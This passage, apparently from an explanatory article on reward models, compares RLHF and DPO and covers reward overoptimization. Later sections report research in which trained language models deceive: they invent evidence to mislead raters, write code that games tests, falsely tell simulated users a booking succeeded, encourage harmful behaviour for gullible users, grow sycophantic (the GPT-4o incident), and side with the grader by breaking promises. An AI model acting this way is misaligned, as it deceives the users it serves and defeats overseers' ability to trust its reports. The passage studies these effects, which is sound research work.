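Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on what the policy is likely to write. A mistaken score usually makes almost no difference if the policy hardly ever produces the response. In the earlier example, the response that the reference model wrote once in a million times would dominate the ideal policy's output, but the policy might never produce it during a training run of ordinary length.

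Some errors even speed up training. Suppose that a policy writes a poor answer 70% of the time, a mediocre one 29% and an excellent one 1%, and that their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.155. In the simplest case, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

This is 0.100 for the mediocre answer and 0.008 for the excellent one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer about 12 times as strongly, and Shang's team prove that it can get stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer a 0, the average falls to 0.01, the policy moves slightly away from the mediocre answer, and only the excellent answer becomes more likely.

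The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. For real language models, Shang and colleagues devised versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation was sometimes weak, so even these measures can't reliably replace a training run.

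### Matching the reward model to the policy

How much accuracy matters also depends on how the developer uses the scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models that had done well on the original RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on this one.

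The team first used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. This task suits an accuracy test because only the top-ranked response counts and the policy never changes. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however close together its scores are.

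When the team trained policies, however, a more accurate reward model brought little benefit above a fairly low threshold. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO on the comparisons used for some of the reward models had raised that average to 60.3. Very weak reward models produced weak policies. But among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO one, and the best PPO run did better than DPO.

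Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B descend from the same base model, but reward models built on the Llama version often failed to improve the Tülu policy, including some with the highest benchmark scores. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix this. Results also fell, though less severely, when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. All the reward models tested split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so the experiments don't show what happens with less closely related models.

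The public reward model behind *Rufus-Air* scores 78.4 on this benchmark, not far below the top score of 84.1, but that score doesn't show whether the model suits the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished model. Developers can then train their own from the same starting point as the policy, with prompts like the ones the policy will train on.

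## Why an extra model can help when it adds no information

If a developer follows Malik's advice, the reward model and the policy start from the same network and may learn from the same comparisons. DPO would use that network and those comparisons too, so it isn't obvious what the reward model can contribute.

Information theory makes the doubt precise. Let X be what people prefer, Y the file of comparisons, and Z anything a computer calculates from that file. By the data-processing inequality,

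information about X in Z ≤ information about X in Y

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, explains that processing data can reduce noise or make a calculation feasible, but it can't "create information out of thin air".

Suppose seven of ten raters prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to their votes scores A 0.85 higher than B. The gap would be the same if 700 of 1,000 raters had preferred A, which is much stronger evidence, so the scores lose the information about how many people voted. Generating new responses can't restore it, because the same reward model labels them. The reward model's pretraining supplies a lot of knowledge about writing, but DPO also starts from a pretrained model.

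The inequality concerns what a learner with unlimited computing power could extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it a poor guide to real learners. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules already determine the best moves, so by the usual measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, but nobody could have found those moves just by reading the rules. A file of comparisons might likewise determine a better policy than the one DPO finds. That would explain how an extra step can help, but not why the step should be fitting a reward model.

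### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under certain conditions RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover. They assume that the reward model can express the same set of scores as the policy's implicit rewards, that training finds the exact optimum at every stage, and that the policy network can represent the ideal solution. For simplicity, they also assume that each optimum is unique.

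Fitting a reward model and running DPO minimize the same loss on the same comparisons, so if both can produce the same set of scores, they arrive at the same ones. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy whose implicit rewards equal those scores, which is the policy DPO has already found.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats human-written answers as winners and the policy's own answers as losers. In a simplified version of SPIN, the policy's answers have no effect on the average update. Raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the policy writes it changes nothing, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The simplified method therefore only imitates the human answers.

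Real training seems to nearly meet the first condition, since a reward model is usually a copy of the policy with a new final layer. If the theorem applied in practice, online training would waste compute.

### A controlled test on Reddit summaries

To test this, Swamy's team used the same Reddit posts as Stiennon's team. They took Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and trained them to imitate human-written summaries. They then trained one version on about 93,000 human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they fitted a reward model of the same kind to the same comparisons. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst, again with the DPO loss.

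Both versions started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. The researchers had spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three runs of each version, and the policies trained on fresh summaries clearly won. A round of online training also improved a finished DPO policy without new human labels, and it helped more than a second pass over the stored comparisons.

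The online policy might only have learned to score well with GPT-4o. The team therefore also scored the policies on a formula that combines their fit to the stored comparisons with a KL penalty, and online training still scored higher.

Some differences between the versions remained. The best and worst of 25 summaries may differ more clearly than two summaries that raters happened to see. When online training started from a finished DPO policy, that policy also became the new reference model, which let training move further from the original. But the runs that started from the imitation stage all had the same reference model, and online training did better there too.

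### Explanations that don't cover everything

Tang's team concluded that the fresh responses themselves make the difference. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, since those responses bring no new human judgements. In principle, someone with the reward model could calculate the best policy without sampling from the current one. This objection is theoretical, however, and Finzi's point applies to it, since what is possible in principle may be far beyond a real training run.

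Swamy also worked on Song's paper, which attributed the gap between offline and online training to coverage and drift. The new paper includes this as part of its explanation. But HyPO, which penalizes drift on fresh responses, didn't match fully online training, and SimPO, a direct method with no reference model, has done well on several benchmarks. In the summary experiment, offline and online training restrained drift in the same way, but the gap remained.

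Perhaps fresh responses make the optimization easier, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku puzzle, a comparison Swamy's team makes. Once a puzzle has only one solution, extra numbers are redundant, but they make it much quicker to solve. If fresh responses work the same way, more of them should help. The team nearly tripled the online training data by adding posts from the imitation stage, and the win rate barely moved. This result counts against the explanation, although the first batch may already have given all the help that fresh responses can give.

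Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The original comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online training still improved a finished DPO policy, but from the imitation stage it only roughly matched offline DPO. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabeling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labeled. The result also fits Tang's explanation fairly well, since the advantage of the first online round disappeared once the stored responses came from the starting policy.

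Finally, reward models may judge unfamiliar responses better, as Lin's team had found. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers built from the same network: an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without a reference model. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of many new summaries. The reward model's lead on familiar kinds of summary might therefore account for its lead on unfamiliar ones. Razin and colleagues attribute the lead on familiar kinds to the implicit reward's dependence on wording, but Swamy's team have a different explanation.

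### Judging a summary and writing one

The reward model may have less to learn than the policy. Checking a finished Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour, and computer scientists believe that many problems are like this. If judging summaries is also simpler than writing them, a model may need fewer comparisons to learn to judge them than to learn to write them.

A made-up case shows why the policy's task is harder. Suppose that raters care only whether a summary of the beach post mentions the first date, and that mentioning it is worth 2 points. The reference model opens half its summaries with the man's nerves and half with the plan for the day. After the first opening it mentions the date 10% of the time, and after the second it does so 50% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy is:

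| Opening | Reference model uses it | Best policy uses it | Reference model then mentions the date | Best policy then mentions the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man's nerves | 50% | 28% | 10% | 45% |
| The plan for the day | 50% | 72% | 50% | 88% |

The reward model only has to learn to check for the date. The policy also has to change how it opens, although raters have no opinion about openings, and the right change depends on how the reference model tends to continue. In a real summary, every token involves a similar forecast about the rest of the text. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over those tokens, so DPO has to learn all the forecasts from the comparisons. RLHF learns the rule from the comparisons and works out the forecasts by generating and scoring summaries, which takes computing power but no more labels.

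Fitting a reward model first also narrows the search for a policy. If raters might be following any of 100 simple rules, there are only 100 policies to consider, one for each rule. DPO searches every policy the network can represent, including those that are ideal for no simple rule. Swamy's team prove that DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the policies that are ideal for simple rewards. Nobody knows a practical way to impose that restriction except by fitting a reward model first.

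The reward model in the experiment was as large as the policy, so it could also have learned complicated rules. The explanation therefore works only if training favours simple rules when they fit the data. Neural networks often behave this way, for reasons researchers still debate. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because with a limited number of comparisons, training can reach different answers depending on how the score is computed. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage should disappear.

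There is some direct evidence that summaries are easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. We would expect this if the rule for judging summaries is simple, but disagreement among the raters could also limit how well a reward model of any size can do.

### Where the gap should disappear

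If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is about as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the policy summarized each post in two words. Such a short summary leaves hardly anything to forecast, so choosing the words is nearly the same problem as scoring them. GPT-4o wrote and compared the summaries used for training. Online training from a finished DPO policy raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point, measured on 6,000 posts.

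The second task made judging harder instead. It replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human-written summary. To predict this score exactly, a model would have to contain the information in the human summary for every post, and a model with that information could produce the summaries itself. Online training brought no improvement on this task. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

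Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result also has other explanations. A reward model that has never seen the human summary can't score new text well by ROUGE-L, and nobody expects training on poor labels to help. The two-word result is harder to explain another way, though two-word summaries may differ too little in quality for any method to gain much.

Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, and the gap between online and offline training stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points throughout. On the simplest reading of their explanation, the reward model's advantage should be largest when labels are scarce and shrink as more are added. They reply that the reward model may learn more complicated rules as it gets more data, while each rule remains simpler than the matching policy. They think the full dataset is still far too small to teach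 a policy everything about writing summaries. That is possible, but their explanation then fits a constant gap as well as a shrinking one, so the constant gap gives it little support.

Razin and colleagues object that a policy can learn to judge answers through its implicit reward without learning to write correct ones. They prove that learning to judge need only raise the probability of correct answers by a constant factor. In one test, the task was to find a route through every point of a network and back to the start. The implicit reward identified valid routes 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for a reward model, although the policy never wrote a valid route. So the difficulty of writing can't be a general reason for DPO's less accurate scores, though DPO did produce a policy that was useless for this task.

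Later experiments suggest that the benefit of judging depends on the size of the model. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained on their own pairwise judgements of their outputs. The trained model beat the original in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and in 75.2% at 14 billion. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter model to judge raised its accuracy by 10%, but the same training barely helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When that small model judged its own answers, the policy didn't improve. A very small model may also be bad at judging, in which case it needs a more capable judge.

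The online advantage can also change in size with scale. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and found that online training beat DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. Swamy's team used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and tested them almost entirely on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge, so their results are a weak basis for predicting the gap in a large chatbot or an agent that works for hours. They expect the gap to be wider for long tasks, which require more planning, but they didn't test any.

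### What each model can represent

The theorem assumes that both models it compares can represent what they need to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It supposes unlimited comparisons and training that always finds the optimum, and compares the methods by their true reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Which method does better depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the ideal policy.

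| | Network can represent the ideal policy | Network can't represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Reward model can't represent it** | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can manage. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the raters' choices, which isn't always the same one. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly this can go. Their policy chooses among three responses but has only one adjustable number, so raising the probability of A always lowers that of B relative to C, and the reverse. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. With β at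 1, the results are:

| Response | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| B | 1 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO correctly learns that B is better than C, but it can raise B above C only by pushing down A, the best response. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even though the raters made no systematic mistakes and the number of comparisons was unlimited. DPO would have done much better if most of the comparisons had involved A, so the outcome depends on which pairs people happened to judge. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra adjustable variables, which agreed better with held-out human preferences in their tests on language models.

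Fresh responses don't always solve this problem. Shi's team construct a case in which online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even when the preferences are accurate and the pairs are chosen to speed up learning.

DPO does better when the reward model is weaker than the policy. Suppose that raters value both accuracy and humour, but the reward model is too limited to recognize a joke. RLHF then trains the policy for accuracy alone, while DPO can still learn about humour from the comparisons. Developers use reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues mention one with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI used to train a policy with 175 billion. They also suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov's original experiments, where the reward model began as GPT-2 Large.

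If both models fall short in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO again perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. Online DPO corrects its scores on responses from the current policy, whereas the reward model in ordinary RLHF stays fixed. This assumes that accurate labels are available for those new responses.

Shi's team tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a dataset of safety preferences, using another model to supply the true reward. They limited a network by freezing some of its layers. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was half frozen. Online DPO won when the policy could train fully and most of the reward model was frozen. Freezing layers is a crude way to make a model less capable, and real developers can't directly determine which of the four cases they are in. But the forecasting problem in the beach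 example applies to any policy that writes one token at a time, which makes the policy more likely to be the one that falls short when the two models are the same size.

### Ten features out of a thousand

With a limited number of comparisons, RLHF can do better even if both models are good enough. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which the policy writes just two tokens. The model describes each choice of token with d numbers, or features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first token. A reward model can take advantage of this by fitting an explanation that uses only a few features. The policy can't, because its choice of the first token must also account for the likely second token, and predicting that token can involve all d features.

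The researchers measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between two responses. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants, it is of order

DPO: d / n

reward model restricted to k features: k × log d / n

If d is 1,000, k is 10 and n is 10,000, DPO's error is 0.1 and the reward model's is 10 × 6.9 / 10,000, or about 0.007. DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to match the reward model.

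The proof doesn't fully cover this example. It shows that no method of fitting the DPO policy can do better than d / n, but only once n is of order d², about a million comparisons here. The reward model's figure also depends on finding the best set of 10 features among about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. For a method that a computer can run efficiently, Shi's team prove only that the error is at most of order √(k × log d / n). That is 0.083 with 10,000 comparisons, hardly better than DPO's 0.1, and 0.008 with a million, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The efficient method may do much better than its guarantee, but the large advantage in this example was calculated for a method that nobody could run at this size.

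Real rewards may also depend on a larger share of the features. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a good reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features available to its final layer. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the reward model's advantage from 14 times to between 2 and 3.5 times. Developers don't normally restrict a reward model to a few features, so any benefit has to come from training's tendency to produce simple rules.

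In experiments with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when comparisons were scarce. This supports the general idea, though not the formula. *DDO-RM* (2026), which uses the result to motivate its own method, describes the proofs as "deliberately stylized" and does not claim that reward models always perform better.

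An earlier comparison put more weight on the size of each model. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of d_R features and policies built from d_P features. They measured how far each method's average reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a cost that comes from the KL penalty, the shortfall is of order

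RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (β × n)

With 1,000 features for each model and 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's shortfall is about 0.32. DPO's is 1.0 when β is 0.1, which is too large to guarantee anything. Raising β to 0.32 makes DPO's shortfall equal to RLHF's. A still higher β would reduce this part of DPO's shortfall further but increase the part that comes from the KL penalty. If the reward needs only 100 features while the policy needs 1,000, RLHF's shortfall drops to 0.1 and DPO's doesn't change.

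More data favours DPO in these formulas, because its shortfall shrinks as 1/n and RLHF's only as 1/√n. With a million comparisons, 1,000 features for each method and β at 0.1, DPO's shortfall is 0.01 and RLHF's is 0.03. Shi's result differs because it gives the reward model an advantage even when d_R and d_P are equal, provided few of the features matter. The two analyses also measure different errors, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

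They agree about the case where the reward model can't represent the true reward. In Nika's analysis, RLHF then has an extra error that more comparisons can't remove, while DPO can reduce its extra error by using a smaller β as comparisons accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, likewise concludes that neither method is better in general. The choice depends on what the models can represent and how much data the developer has.

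## What training exploits: the reward model, the dataset or the rater

A shortage of data also limits how hard a developer can safely train. A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons makes mistakes, and the standard objection to using one is that the policy will learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Training without a reward model avoids those mistakes, but the policy can still exploit gaps in a stored dataset or the weaknesses of the people who rate its responses.

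### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose that the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The errors average zero across all responses, but a response is more likely to get the highest score if its error is positive, so picking the highest-scoring response tends to pick an overrated one. The highest of 16 scores is on average about 2.5 above the mean, with half of that coming from quality and half from error. The highest of 1,000 is about 4.6 above the mean, split the same way, so the average overrating grows from 1.25 to 2.3. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more common.

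True quality still rises in this example, though only half as fast as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that quality always rises if quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Responses get worse only if the reward model makes bigger mistakes on unusual responses. Suppose that one response in a thousand contains a trick that earns the top score but makes the response useless. The trick turns up in 1% of samples of 10 responses, 63% of samples of 1,000 and over 99% of samples of 5,000. Choosing from more responses therefore helps at first and then does harm. In the paper's own example, longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, so a reward model may keep rewarding extra words after they have stopped helping.

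### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring this with people would have taken too many labels, so Gao's team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" rater and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then used each small model both to train a policy with PPO and to pick the best of n responses from the starting policy.

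The true reward rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

best of n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Broadly, α describes the early gains and β how strongly over-optimization reduces them. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, reinforcement learning raises the true reward to 3.1 at a KL divergence of about 106. Further training lowers it, and the gain is gone by a KL divergence of about 790. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

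Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, while training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

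Gao's team found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and fitted models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then used each fitted model to pick the best of a growing number of responses, up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward reached. This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. The logarithm without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth was clearly slow, even when simulated disagreement among raters changed a third of the labels.

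Their theory also gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit. Doubling M adds only about 0.7 to the useful KL divergence.

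A developer can't apply this formula directly, because nobody knows p for a real task and the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, whereas neural networks do generalize. Aouad's team also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and Gao's team had found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n selection does for the same improvement.

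### Over-optimization without a reward model

The policies that Tang's team trained on stored comparisons also got worse after a certain point, although they had no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

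With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, most policies did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of the first pass. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest hardly declined at all with the IPO loss. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The similar curves are therefore weak evidence of a similar cause.

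A developer would get little warning of the decline from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. Length explained some of what the policies had learned, especially the smallest one, whose implicit reward tracked the number of words much more closely than the larger models' did. But correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization, so the policies must also have been exploiting other features of the data.

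Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how much the comparisons leave undetermined. As in Xu's example, a policy can minimize the DPO loss while mostly writing a response that nobody has judged. That example assumes raters who never disagree, but the same can happen when two raters disagree about a pair of responses that the reference model writes equally often. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives both responses the same probability, however small. In a small test with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, training with any of the three losses made both sequences less probable and moved much of the lost probability to sequences outside the data.

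In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trace the drift to how direct losses restrain the policy. Near the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like the sum of two terms. One widens the gap between the preferred response, A, and the rejected one, B. The other penalizes the square of that gap:

[log(policy's A / reference's A) − log(policy's B / reference's B)]²

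If the policy has just written A and B, reducing the squared term has the same effect, on average, as reducing the KL divergence. If A and B are stored responses, the effects are roughly the same only while the policy is close to the reference model. Once the policy has moved further away, reducing the squared term tends to make both stored responses less likely and responses nobody has labeled more likely. In an example with four possible responses and a very small β, the squared term pushed the policy in the opposite direction from a real KL penalty.

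Their remedy gives each stored pair a weight:

(policy's A / reference's A) × (policy's B / reference's B)

If training has halved the probability of both responses, the pair counts a quarter as much. The weighted pairs then approximate what the policy would write now, with almost no extra computation, and the method limits extreme weights to keep training stable. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduced over-optimization, especially when β was small. However, weighting can't add information about responses that are missing from the dataset.

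### When people approve of wrong answers

Gao's simulated rater was right by definition, but real raters overlook errors. Even a perfect model of their choices would therefore reward a policy for making those errors. As an example, Gao's team cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in language models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People then judged outputs from before and after training, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Two of the three experiments used a fitted reward model.

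| Task | Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model fitted to votes from a public chatbot arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests, with no reward model | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

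Correctness barely improved in any of them. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests to check a program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

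The question-answering results are doubtful, however. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and about 87% of the time that was too little to determine the answer. When they reran the experiment with a newer model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

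Chandna and colleagues reran only the experiment with the arena votes and did not repeat the human study. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. That flaw is smaller, so the programming experiment, which used no learned reward model, provides the stronger evidence. In it, the policy exploited a crude check that resembled the raters' own. Chandna's team agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

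### When users reward the wrong thing

Users are easier to exploit than paid raters because the policy can learn something about them from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this without a fitted reward model. Language models played the users and rated each new response, and the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained with KTO on its best- and worst-rated conversations. After each round of training, the updated policy talked to the simulated users again.

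In one setting, a user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The policy scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

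Common safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in public safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from learning to lie about the booking, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

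The experiment shows that a policy can learn to deceive users without a reward model in between. It can't show how often this would happen with real people, because the users were simulated and the researchers wrote some of them to be gullible. Williams and colleagues expect other training methods to produce the same deception, because it comes from the feedback.

In April 2025, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company finished the release on April 25, saw by April 27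 that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI does not say whether it fitted a reward model to the thumbs data. It probably used some predictor, because its training involves scoring new responses that no user has seen. If so, the predictor may have worked as intended, since users do sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The checks before the release also relied partly on users' immediate reactions, and none of the formal checks measured flattery. A small live test looked good, but its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

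### What people notice and fixed scorers miss

A reward model that doesn't change during training always gives the same text the same score, so a policy can use one trick in millions of responses. A person who reads a few dozen of them will notice the repetition. Meta's chatbot kept saying goodbye unprompted because the model that predicted heart reactions kept rewarding the goodbyes, but anyone reading a sample of conversations could have seen that something was wrong. An attentive reader also rejects gibberish, padding and answers to the wrong question, even when a faulty reward model scores them highly.

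People miss more errors when they lack the time or means to check for them. In Wen's experiment, raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. A fixed set of thorough tests would have caught most of the wrong programs that raters approved. The simulated traveller couldn't see the booking error, but a program with access to the tool's output could have caught the lie every time. Such a program also doesn't get tired or respond to flattery.

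A reward model trained on the choices of tired or flattered raters will reproduce those choices. It has the raters' weaknesses as well as its own, and freezing the model preserves both. A fixed scorer catches what raters miss only when it uses better information than they had, such as a tool's error messages or a full set of tests.

### Models that side with the grader

Gao's team warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a possible step toward such manipulation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

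Such a model is hard to detect, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore tried to change the model's beliefs by training two copies on invented documents that described opposite preferences. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that each could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

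The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader across 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary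 version.

The paper counts reward models, automatic tests and monitoring systems as graders, and doesn't single out reward models fitted to human choices. Its main results come from one training run, and the versions of o3 that users received had gone through safety training. Still, the findings suggest a problem that a more accurate reward model might not solve. If a model behaves honestly only because it believes the grader rewards honesty, correcting the grader's mistakes improves its behaviour only where it expects to be graded.

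### What each defence requires

| Defence | What the developer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
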